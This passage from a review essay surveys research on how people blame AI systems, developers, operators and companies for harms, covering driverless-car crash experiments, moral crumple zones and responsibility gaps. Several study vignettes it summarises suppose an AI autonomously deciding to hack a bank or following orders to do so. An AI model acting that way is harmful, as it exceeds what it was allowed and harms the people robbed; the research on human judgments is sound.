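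#### The same act by a human

The third study swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table compares its ratings with those from the second study.

| Role | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses to hack after a request for money | 93 | 80 | 94 | 74 |
| Hacks on instructions | 84 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Gives instructions to hack | 82 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
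| Asks only for money | 51 | 27 | 50 | 26 |

Participants saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, and blamed the human more, in every role. The gap in blame was 40 points when the hacking was on instructions but only 20 when it was chosen. Carro and Lagnado explain this by arguing that people think a human can refuse an order and an AI can't, or not to the same extent. An AI that picks its own method loses most of that excuse, so people treat it more like a human, though they still blame it less.

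The comparison is weakened by the fact that the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people to them at random. Some of the role-swapped stories are also rather strange, because the AI wants the money to launch its own political campaign. But the result agrees with Wilson and colleagues' findings from their matched cases, and *Perceptions of violations by artificial and human actors* (2022) reports the same difference across several kinds of moral wrong. In that study, blame for artificial agents depended more on their ability and intention for every kind of wrong except harm. People can apparently judge a machine as an agent and still consider it less responsible.

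#### Adding the developer

When people blame "the AI", they might mean the people who made it. Carro and Lagnado's fourth study gives some evidence on this because it includes the developer. In one version, the developer has skipped safety tests that could have revealed the problem, and Brown asks for money and goes grocery shopping, leaving the AI unsupervised. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Brown's at 36. In another version, the developer knows that the AI can attack banks but releases it anyway to beat competitors, and Brown orders the hacking. Participants then rated Brown's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49.

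If people had been using "the AI" as shorthand for its makers, they should have shifted blame from the AI to the developer once the developer appeared. They did not reliably do so in either version. Brown's blame fell instead, from 50 to 36 in the version where he asks only for money, even though he had now been careless as well. This is probably the paper's best evidence that people blame the AI itself, although they blame its developer even more.

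The fifth study fits this view less well. Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted Brown's request and planned the hacking, and a software tool, which carried it out. If people blame whoever makes the choice, they should blame the language model more. But when Brown had asked only for money, participants blamed the tool more (79) than the language model (70). The researchers point out that people also tend to see the person who carries out an act as its main cause when everyone involved is human. Still, people are unlikely to think that a tool following a language model's directions has a guilty mind, so some of the blame probably went to whatever was closest to the damage.

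Like the story of the runaway train, all these stories describe the machine as making a choice. When Brown asks only for money, the story says the AI "took the initiative" and "decided, autonomously" to hack the bank, and no version attributes the hacking to a bug. The open version of George's story suggests that people may be less ready to accept that the machine made a choice when the story doesn't lead them to that view.

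### Belief or manner of speaking

Participants who agree that a robot "knew" about the pollution might not mean it literally, just as people who complain that their printer hates them don't believe that it has feelings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this kind of thinking the intentional stance, in which someone treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires because that is the best way to predict what it will do. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that people can take this stance without believing that the robot's beliefs really exist, and that few researchers who study robots have set out to ask them about this. *LLMorphism* (2026) refers to earlier work in which people also applied social rules to computers that they knew were artificial.

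Stuart and Kneer tried to test the objection by offering participants more cautious wordings. After the main ratings, participants saw four statements on one screen, saying that Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted, that Jarvis "knew" it (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. Someone who had spoken loosely about the robot could now reject "knew" and accept "had information". But participants did not prefer the cautious wordings more when Jarvis was a robot than when Jarvis was a human.

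This is a fair test, but it may not show that participants believed the robot had a mind. They treated the company the same way, and most people who say that a company knew about a leak presumably don't think it has a mind of its own. They may just use "know" in a broad sense. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday talk of an AI's beliefs and desires can be taken seriously if we understand those states in undemanding terms. On this reading, participants could mean literally that the robot knew about the pollution without thinking that it had any conscious experience of knowing.

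When people explain their judgements, they differ over whether an AI can be blamed at all. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025), in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, told 298 people about a patient who harms herself a few hours after a session with an AI or a human therapist. On average, participants blamed both therapists equally. One thought that the AI should have recognised how serious the crisis was, but another objected that it was a computer program and "cannot carry ANY culpability". An average blame score can therefore combine people who see the AI as a culprit with people who think it absurd to ask whether it is one. Participants also thought that the AI was less able than the human to foresee the harm when the therapist was uncaring or merely followed a script, yet they blamed it no less. If they had been judging its mind as they judge a human's, they should have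 blamed it less.

People's predictions about a machine don't show whether they believe it has a mind or only talk as if it does. A passenger who believes that a self-driving car wants to turn left and one who only talks that way will both expect it to turn left. How people behave toward a machine may reveal more. Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, found that seeing a robot correctly identify where a ball was, in a demonstration of reasoning about minds, changed what participants said about its mental states but not how they behaved in a game with it.

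Punishment is another possible measure. Eng and Yam report in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* that people think machines can do wrong and punish them for it, but get less sense of justice from this than from punishing a human. They may not have believed the machine was guilty, or they may think it guilty but find the punishment hollow because they believe it can't suffer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure beliefs about guilt and suffering separately.

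The questionnaires are also a problem. Galvez and Hanono (2024) reviewed 501 papers in search of good self-report measures of the mental states people attribute to humanoid robots. Only 11 qualified, and they found no standard scale. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) adds that people find it hard to report their beliefs about the nature of AI accurately, so asking them directly whether a robot really knows something might not reveal what they believe.

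Researchers might learn more by asking the same people whether an AI really knew what it was doing and how much they blame it. If people who call "knew" a figure of speech blame the AI as much as everyone else does, belief in a machine mind does not drive the blame. There is some reason to expect this result, since Nguyen and colleagues found only weak links between how humanlike mock jurors thought an AI was and how much they blamed it.

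## The view that blame goes to the people and companies behind the AI

On a third view, the distinction between act and accident matters little, because people judge the harm as company conduct in both cases. Whether they think a driverless car chose to go or its sensor failed, they soon ask who put it on the road. Somebody designed and approved the software that made the bad choice, and somebody made the faulty sensor. People also usually want something from whoever they blame, such as an apology, compensation or better conduct next time, and a company can provide these when a car can't.

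Some of the earlier results fit this view. When the factory robot George killed Lucy, participants blamed the company and the developers more than the robot, even if George had done it on purpose. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a careless developer more than the AI that had decided to hack the bank. But these ratings show only that people blame the makers when a researcher asks about them. It would be stronger evidence if people mentioned the makers without being asked, as a reason for excusing the machine.

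### How people explain their blame

In studies by Lima and colleagues, participants rated from 0 to 6 how much they blamed an AI, its developer and its "user" (the firm or hospital that ran it) for a decision, and explained each rating in their own words. In the first study, 209 Americans read that a technology firm's AI had rejected Taylor's application for a job as a software developer. In two further studies, with 406 and 538 participants, Taylor went to a hospital with symptoms of a serious illness, and an AI classed the case as non-critical. After an eight-hour wait, Taylor either received medication or died. Depending on the version, the AI gave no reason for its decision, an ordinary reason or a discriminatory one.

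The details of the case affected blame most for the humans and organisations. Taylor's death raised blame for the hospital more than for anyone else, while a discriminatory reason had its largest effect on blame for the developer. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, since a developer can decide how the system reasons and a hospital can decide whether to rely on it. Participants also thought the AI had less of an obligation to make sure the decision was right (2.7 to 3.3 out of 6) than the developer or the organisation (4.0 to 4.9). In the Path Model's terms, they placed the obligation to prevent the harm mostly on humans.

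The researchers then sorted participants' explanations of how much they had blamed the AI into categories, and an explanation could fall into more than one. They left out 160 people whose answers were unclear or blamed nobody in particular. The table shows how much higher or lower blame was when an explanation made each point.

| Point made in the explanation | Participants | AI | Developer | Firm or hospital |
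|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine made the decision or is to blame | 417 | +1.8 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Blaming a machine makes no sense | 174 | −1.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| People programmed the machine | 443 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| People should have supervised it, or its user is to blame | 194 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The changes of 0.1 or less could be due to chance, and so could the −0.3 for developers.

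Lima and colleagues conclude that people take one of three attitudes to blaming AI. Some accept that a machine can be blamed and blame it about as much as the humans. Others reject the idea and give the machine almost no blame. The rest see the AI as a subordinate of the people who built and run it, and blame it moderately.

The details of the case alone accounted for 3% of the variation in blame for the AI. Adding participants' explanations raised this to 44%, which suggests that these attitudes matter a great deal. However, participants wrote their explanations after giving their ratings, so they may have come up with the attitudes to justify the ratings. Someone who had just given the AI a zero, for example, would naturally write that software can't be to blame.

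The belief that programmers control AI seems hard to shift, even for systems that learn on their own. In the third study, the researchers told some participants that the AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer, but this barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had over its decision.

Even so, participants' explanations support only a moderate version of the view that people look past the machine. Of those whose answers the researchers could sort, about 45% mentioned programming, but 42% pointed to the machine's own part in the decision. Many people evidently don't look past the machine, at least for a while.

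### Reminding people of the programmers

If people already blame the humans behind a machine, reminding them that somebody programmed it should not change their judgments. Chen and Xie (2026) tested such a reminder on 1,002 US adults in *The Alignment Target Problem*. They used the story of the runaway mine train, in which diverting the train would kill one miner to save four. Participants judged a repairman, a robot, a robot programmed by the company's engineers, or the engineers themselves for programming the robot to divert the train.

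| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71% | 73% |
| Robot | 71% | 79% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 62% | 68% |
| Engineers who programmed the robot | 63% | 65% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot alike when the story left out the engineers. A brief mention of programming made them less willing to let the robot sacrifice a miner, and they judged the robot about as strictly as they judged the engineers. This suggests that they had begun to treat the robot's action as the company's.

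Chen and Xie offer two explanations. One is that a repairman makes a single terrible decision under pressure, while engineers who program a robot have plenty of time to think and turn the same decision into a standing rule. The other is that people may object to letting a machine make life-and-death decisions at all. When participants explained their answers, 12% of those who read about the programmed robot mainly objected that robots are not moral agents, compared with 8% of those who read about the robot alone. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't separate them.

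The effect is fairly small. Answers about the programmed robot differed reliably from answers about the plain robot on both questions, but answers about the engineers differed reliably from those about the plain robot only on what they should do. Chen and Xie asked what was permissible rather than how much blame anyone deserved, and judgments of the two can differ.

The result counts against the view that people look past the machine, because it shows that they don't always do so without prompting. It may matter less outside the laboratory, where news reports about driverless cars often name the company, as the CBS News headline about Waymo did. Readers may therefore get a reminder that most participants in experiments don't.

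### When blame stops at the nearest human

People who don't blame the AI may blame an employee who was working with it rather than the company. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 participants on loan decisions at a bank. In the first, participants imagined that they processed applications with a colleague or an AI, and that an internal audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending. They then divided responsibility between themselves and their teammate on a slider from 0 to 100.

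Participants took more responsibility when the teammate was an AI (48 points) than when it was a human (41). The gap was larger in the other three studies, between 9 and 14 points, and it appeared whether participants judged themselves or someone else. It was about the same for a filing error that made another team work overtime as for falsified financial records. Nyilasy and colleagues call this effect AI-induced human responsibility. The effect is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame, and the stories did not indicate which teammate had made the mistake.

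The researchers attribute the effect to people seeing an AI as less free to act than a human, because it works within limits that others have set. In the study that tested this, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. In another study, participants clearly saw less mind in the AI teammate, but their ratings of mind did not account for the effect. The autonomy explanation agrees with Carro and Lagnado's suggestion that people excuse an AI because they think it can't refuse an order.

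But the slider only let participants divide responsibility between the two members of a pair, so they could not blame the bank's managers for buying a bad system or telling staff to trust it. The studies therefore show that people hold a human more responsible when paired with an AI than when paired with another human, but not that they would hold the loan officer more responsible than the bank. In the first study, participants still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI when it was paired with a human.

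In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes what can happen when blame stops at the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, and so protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had chosen to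 keep the reactor running.

Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the plane's nose when they needed to lower it. American news outlets focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had started to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

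Elish argues that a moral crumple zone is built into the way such systems work, though it can resemble ordinary scapegoating. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When the handover itself goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under those rules, even if nobody at the manufacturer tries to shift the blame.

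The pilots and the manufacturer are both, in a sense, humans behind the machine, but they differed in how much control they had. The manufacturer chose the sensors and designed the handover, while the pilots had about four minutes to deal with the consequences. Someone who blames only the pilots is blaming people rather than the machine, but still overlooks most of the company's conduct.

Blame sometimes reaches the manufacturer. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, which led to lawsuits against its maker. Elish points out that the public learned of these accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no sign that the machine had malfunctioned except patients' reports of pain. Blame may therefore be most likely to fall on an operator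 rather than the manufacturer when the public learns of an accident quickly and the operator seems to have had a chance to intervene.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea and relied on press coverage, so the cases don't show how often this happens or what the public thought. Calling somebody a moral crumple zone also implies that they get more blame than they deserve, which is an ethical judgment as well as a psychological one. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants may have been unfair to the loan officer, but nobody can tell because the stories leave out who made the mistake.

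*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) compares drivers and soldiers with people who hand the same tasks to autonomous vehicles or robot soldiers. Participants placed less blame on the people who had handed over the task, and redirected blame to others as these people became less involved in the harm. This suggests that a passenger asleep in the back of a driverless taxi would be much less likely to absorb blame that would otherwise go to others than an employee whose job is to watch the road and take over.

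### Whether people always find someone to blame

Some philosophers think that an autonomous system can cause a harm for which nobody is responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that the aircraft can't be responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it. He also argues that its programmer and commander aren't responsible, because they couldn't control or predict what it would do. He compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

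John Danaher adds that people want to punish somebody for a serious harm whether or not anyone deserves it. If so, they may turn on an innocent programmer, or lose trust in courts that refuse to convict anyone. He calls the mismatch between this desire and the lack of anyone who deserves punishment a "retribution gap".

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot is either an experienced human named Woods or EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7. They answered separate questions about who had caused the deaths, so they were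 less likely to confuse responsibility with cause.

In all three countries, participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent Woods. They held the AI less responsible than Woods, but its average rating was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany and close to the middle in Japan. So people did find someone to hold responsible, as Danaher expected, and the average rating for the general and the AI together did not differ reliably from the average for the general and Woods.

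This partly supports the view that people blame the humans and companies behind an AI instead of the AI itself. If participants had done so completely, they would have rated EMEX2's responsibility near the bottom of the scale and shifted all of Woods's responsibility to the general. But they held the general who sent the AI less responsible than they held Woods when he dropped the bomb himself. Kneer and Christen didn't ask about the company that built EMEX2, so some participants may have blamed the company but had no way to say so.

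The experiment also does not settle whether the general deserves the blame. If Sparrow is right, participants were unfair to him. Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, and some argue that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon must answer for it much as a supervisor answers for staff. On their account, participants were right to hold the general more responsible but wrong to hold EMEX2 responsible as well.

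### Whether blaming the machine shields its makers

Danaher warns that manufacturers and owners could escape blame by exploiting people's readiness to blame robots. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes the same worry about scapegoating, in which an institution says that the algorithm made the decision and the people who chose, trained and deployed the algorithm are overlooked.

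In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth. They allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved, knowing that it had a 90% error rate and that very few patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. The company did not blame the machine, and its defence drew attention to its staff, who could end up taking the blame as the crumple zone. This is nearly the opposite of what the scapegoat argument implies.

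The scapegoat argument also assumes that blame is limited, so that any blame placed on the machine is taken off its makers. The evidence for this is weak. In Lima and colleagues' studies, participants who pointed to the machine's own role blamed the developer slightly more. They may have thought of the AI and its developer as much the same thing, or blamed the developer as people blame a boss for an employee's mistake. In Joo's experiments, giving an AI a mind reduced the company's share of responsibility when the shares had to add up to 100%, but not when participants could rate each party freely.

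People can therefore blame an AI without blaming the company any less. Killoran and Park go further and argue that blaming an AI can help investigators find the people responsible, even though the AI itself can't be responsible. When people complain that they don't understand how a system reached its decision, its makers may have failed to explain it. Complaints that nobody could overrule it suggest that the organisation using it gave up too much control. If people say that a system should never have been allowed to do something, the rules for its design or use may need to change.

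This is a sensible way to read complaints, but Killoran and Park propose it in an opinion article and don't test it. It also depends on somebody following up the complaint. An insurer that receives a thousand angry letters about its algorithm could investigate the managers who bought it, or it could only replace the algorithm.

The worry is stronger where institutions have to divide blame. Study participants can rate everyone six out of six for blame, but a court that splits damages by percentage of fault must divide a fixed total, much as some of Joo's participants had to. Excluding the AI also doesn't guarantee that its share will go to the company. Nguyen and colleagues describe a "blame leakage" in which mock jurors who learn that an AI can't be legally at fault shift its blame to the victim or the user.

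## Whether a machine driver is blamed more than a human for the same crash

Car crashes allow a fairly direct comparison of the three views, because researchers can describe the same crash twice and change only the driver. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian and kills her. Half the participants read that a human was driving, and half read that software was.

If people judge machines by their outcomes, they should blame the software more than a human driver, because they more readily excuse a human who meant no harm. The gap should grow with the damage, regardless of what the driver could have foreseen. If people judge the software as an agent, they should blame it as much as a human for the same mistake, or slightly less if they think it has less freedom to act, and more only if it was better able to prevent the crash. If they hold the people behind the software responsible, they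 should blame the software itself little whenever there is a human or a company to blame instead.

### When two drivers share the car

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who watches and steps in to correct mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver wrongly swerved and killed a pedestrian. In others, the primary driver headed straight for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was on a 100-point scale. In the first three studies, they also rated how much each driver had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

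When only the secondary driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more than the other by 64 points in the first study and 58 in the second. Whether a driver was a human or a machine changed the blame by only 2 or 3 points, which the researchers did not treat as a real effect. People who judge a machine as an agent would answer like this, because they would base blame on who did something wrong rather than on the kind of driver.

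When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain story | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Plain story | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Dilemma between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Story laid out as a news article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Same article, national sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The result is consistent across the studies, but its size varies. Studies 4 and 5 used the same article, so the gap probably fell from 10.7 points to 2.6 because the participants were different. The first four studies recruited Mechanical Turk workers, whose median age was 32 or 33 where recorded. The fifth used a sample matched to the US population, with a median age of 49. In that sample the machine scored about 66 and the human about 69, so the average American may see little difference between them.

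In the second study, participants gave the machine 76 points of blame when it drove alone, 60 when it drove with a human watching, and 49 when it watched a human drive. The machine failed to avoid the pedestrian in all three cases, so the gap arose because participants blamed it less when a human was also in control.

*Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press release about the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, suggests that the public does not yet see such a car as an independent agent that can decide freely. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants blamed a machine that swerved into a pedestrian by itself about as much as a human who did the same. It seems more likely that people are willing to blame a machine but prefer a human culprit when one is available. Stuart and Kneer suggested something similar to explain why participants excused a robot when its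 pollution made people ill.

A human supervisor can be blamed despite having had little chance to prevent the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants accepted that a driver whose mind had wandered was less aware of the road and less able to step in, but they held the driver no less responsible. Earlier studies had found that people shift responsibility to the vehicle or its maker when the car has no pedals, steering wheel or other means of taking over. Participants thus seem to care much more about whether a human could have taken over in principle than about whether that was realistic. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, and it fits poorly with the Path Model's emphasis on capacity.

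People don't hold only the human responsible, though. *Intelligence brings responsibility* describes a driver with an AI assistant that was either on or inactive. When the car crashed, participants held the human less responsible if the assistant was on (d = 0.54) and the AI more responsible (d = 0.95). Having the assistant on raised the AI's responsibility much more when there was no crash (d = 3.49). Participants must therefore have counted credit for a safe drive as responsibility, as well as blame for a bad one, so studies that measure responsibility don't always measure blame.

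### When there is only one driver

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, used stories with only one driver. Each participant read several stories in which the driver made a mistake and crashed. The driver was always human for some participants and always a machine for others. Participants rated the driver's blame from 0 to 100. The first study had 198 participants and the second had 317.

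Participants blamed the machine more in both studies. The gap was fairly small, about 0.3 standard deviations, and in the second study it was unclear whether it existed in simple situations. The difficulty of the situation affected blame far more. Average blame in the second study was 73 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

The researchers had expected people to make different allowances for each kind of driver. A drunk person who jumps in front of the car might be harder for a human to avoid, because a machine can react faster. A broken-down vehicle that a driver can pass only by illegally crossing the centre line might be harder for a machine to handle. But participants blamed the machine more in both complex and novel situations.

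Franklin and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. Participants who read about a machine driver thought a mistake was slightly more likely than those who read about a human driver did. However, they answered after reading five stories about crashes, which could easily have lowered their opinion of the driver. The researchers think people may instead hold machines to a higher standard regardless of how well they expect them to drive, much as people tend to want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. Participants who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, which fits this idea, but trust explained only about 3% of the variation in blame.

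Liu and Du (2021) found a similar gap when they compared crashes caused by the automation in a partly automated car with crashes caused by its human driver. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), participants assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer than to a human driver. When the automation caused the crash, they also thought the victim should get more compensation and judged the crash more severe and less acceptable, whether it injured or killed someone. Liu and Du call this "blame attribution asymmetry" and suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings, which increase blame.

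Participants favored higher compensation when a machine was driving, even though the victim's injury was the same. They may have thought a manufacturer could afford to pay more, or they may have wanted to punish it, and either would suggest that they had the company in mind. But they also judged the crash as more severe, just as Hidalgo and colleagues' participants rated the autonomous excavator's digging as more harmful. In both cases, knowing that a machine was involved seems to have made the event look worse before participants decided who was responsible.

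Liu and Du's comparison has a serious flaw, however. As Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, the automation crashed because of a "malfunction" and the human because of "inattentiveness". The gap Liu and Du found may partly reflect those words, since a malfunction suggests a defective product, while most drivers have been inattentive at some time and might sympathise.

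Awad and colleagues fear that the public will under-react to faults in cars that share control with a human, while Liu and Du fear that it will over-react to crashes caused by automation. Professional judges may over-react too. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich found a bias against self-driving vehicles among 967 trial judges.

### What people expect each driver to foresee

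Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues avoided the difference in wording. They asked 206 people in the UK to imagine riding in a vehicle driven by either an advanced autonomous system or an experienced human, both with an "impeccable safety record". In one of the six scenarios, a child runs out from between parked cars and the vehicle swerves. Depending on the version, it misses everything, hits a parked car without hurting anyone, or hits a parked car and injures the passenger. Participants rated blame on an 11-point scale.

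In five scenarios, participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human only after a collision, not after a near miss. The swerve was the same and only the damage differed, so this supports the view that people judge machines by outcomes. Each participant judged all three endings, which usually weakens the effect of outcome on blame, so the difference might be larger among people who hear of only one ending.

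In the sixth scenario, the vehicle hit pedestrians who stepped out from in front of a stopped bus, and participants blamed a human driver more than a machine. The researchers suspected that people expect a human to realise that passengers leaving a bus may cross the road, but expect a machine to react better to sudden events.

They tested this on another 200 people by varying the warning signs. In one story, two pedestrians at the kerb are either quarrelling fiercely, which might alert a careful driver, or chatting pleasantly, when one suddenly steps into the road. Across four such stories, participants blamed the human more when the warning signs were strong and the machine more when they were weak.

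This is hard to explain if people look only at outcomes. In the Path Model's terms, participants considered whether the driver had the capacity to foresee the danger, and they expected different capacities from a human and a machine. The evidence is not very strong, since the effect was small (about 2% of the variation) and only just significant (p = 0.032). This difference in expectations may still help explain why Franklin and colleagues found no such reversal. They varied how difficult or novel a situation was, but a difficult situation can demand either quick reactions or good anticipation.

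In the first experiment, how much participants trusted autonomous vehicles beforehand had almost no relation to how much they blamed one for an incident. Liu recommends public information campaigns and chances to ride in automated cars, which may make people more comfortable with the cars. But if the experiment's finding is right, people who trust the cars more won't necessarily blame them less.

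### Later evidence

In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied humans and machines that acted independently instead of supervising each other. Their three studies, with 628 participants in total, covered driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that did not, and in the first two studies this difference was about the same for humans and machines. This matches what Awad and colleagues found for stories in which only one driver made a mistake, and it is good evidence that people can apply the same standard to both. But a gap as small as the one Franklin and colleagues found would be easy to miss with samples of this size.

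In the third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether the agent was a human or a machine. People may therefore divide blame even between a person and a machine, though Carro and Lagnado's participants did not reliably blame the AI less when the story also included a developer.

Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025) studied driving and air traffic control in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*. Carro and Lagnado list it with Franklin and colleagues' paper as evidence that people blame automated vehicles more than humans. The conflict with the 2020 paper is more likely due to the design of the studies than to different habits among research groups, since Awad is an author of all three papers.

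*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 162 studies that compared how people respond to artificial agents and to humans who perform equally well. People attributed less agency (g = −0.71, from 11 studies) and less responsibility (g = −0.51, from 12 studies) to the artificial agents. Hedges' g, like d, measures the gap in standard deviations. These results seem at first to suggest that people blame machines less.

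None of these averages is specifically about harm. The responsibility measure combines credit and blame, so it includes people who gave a machine less credit for a success. A separate measure, moral engagement, covers how morally participants behaved towards their partner, for example whether they felt guilty. The meta-analysis also included only studies in which participants interacted with the agent or imagined doing so, which rules out most of the crash studies, where participants read about a crash between strangers.

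The responsibility gap also depended on the method. It was −0.63 in nine online studies of imagined interactions, but only −0.19, and not statistically significant, in three laboratory studies of real-time interactions. Three studies are too few to show that the gap disappears in real life, but they give some reason to doubt that a passenger who had ridden in a driverless car would judge it as participants judge one in a story. The meta-analysis included no studies of generative AI, because none met its criteria, so it may already be a poor guide to how people see current systems.

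### Why the results conflict

Four differences in study design could explain much of the disagreement. The table covers crash studies that described human and machine drivers making the same mistake.

| Difference in design | Effect on blame | How direct the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| One driver or two | The machine gets 76 points alone, but 60 or 49 when it shares control with a human | Random assignment within one study |
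| Error or dilemma | When only one driver chooses wrongly, that driver gets 58 to 64 extra points for an error, but 12 in a dilemma | Separate studies by the same researchers |
| Same person rates both drivers, or different people rate each | With the same person, blame is equal or higher for the human. With different people, it is usually higher for the machine | Studies that also differ in other ways |
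| Participants rate the car or the company | Blame is similar | Random assignment, but no separate analysis of the difference |

The number of drivers is the best-supported explanation. Participants who read about the fully automated car also rated the human inside it, who was only a passenger. The machine's lower score in a shared car must therefore have something to do with the human's part in the driving, not merely with having a second party to rate.

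Dilemmas are less informative about crashes. When a driver must kill either one pedestrian or five, people disagree about which choice is the mistake, and a German ethics commission on automated driving would forbid programming cars to make such trades. Whether the human or the machine gets more blame can then depend on the choice. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment in which a drone pilot could launch a strike that might kill a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. A human pilot got much more blame for cancelling than for launching, but artificial agents got about the same for either.

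Blame ratings may depend on whether each person rates both drivers. People who read about only one driver might judge a machine against other machines and a human against other humans, while someone who rates both has to use one standard. This would explain why Franklin and colleagues found more blame for machines and Meier and colleagues found no difference. But Franklin and colleagues also had only one driver in each story, so their results can't show which of the two design features was responsible.

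The company's role is harder to assess. Awad and colleagues had some participants rate the car and others its manufacturer, then pooled the answers. They suggest the similar scores may mean that participants who blamed the car thought the company deserved punishment. In Franklin and colleagues' studies, participants who were angry with the manufacturer could show it only by blaming the machine, which could have produced the whole gap. But Liu and Du's participants blamed both the automation and its manufacturer more, so letting people blame a company doesn't necessarily reduce the blame they put on the machine.

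Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a human more than an AI for the same deliberate hack. The crash studies may have found a different pattern because drivers rarely mean to kill anyone. These studies support the outcome view when a machine drives alone and hurts someone, but people still make large allowances for difficult situations. If the machine shares control with a human, people tend to blame the human at the wheel. It is still unclear how much of the blame they assign to the machine is meant for its manufacturer.

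### An experiment that could decide

A taxi would make a good test case, because a taxi company can employ human drivers or run driverless cars. Every participant would read about the same taxi failing to brake at a crossing, in wording that mentions neither a decision nor a malfunction. Researchers would vary four details at random:

- The driver is a human or software.
- The pedestrian is in plain view for several seconds or steps out at the last moment.
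- The taxi kills her or narrowly misses her.
- The company has ignored earlier complaints about this driver's braking or has received none.

Participants would first say in their own words who or what was to blame, so that the later questions didn't suggest an answer. Half would then rate both the driver and the company, and half would rate only the driver. With about 1,400 people, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one of the last three details mattered more for software than for a human by 0.3 standard deviations.

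If people judge the software by the outcome, the death should increase blame for the software more than for a human driver, and how long the pedestrian was in view should matter little. If they judge the software as an agent, a longer view should increase blame for it about as much as for a human. If they are judging the company instead, many should name the company without prompting, the ignored complaints should matter most, and participants who can also rate the company should blame the software noticeably less. Putting a human supervisor in some of the driverless taxis would show whether the supervisor shifts blame away from the software, the company or both.

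## How the public, prosecutors and regulators responded to real self-driving crashes

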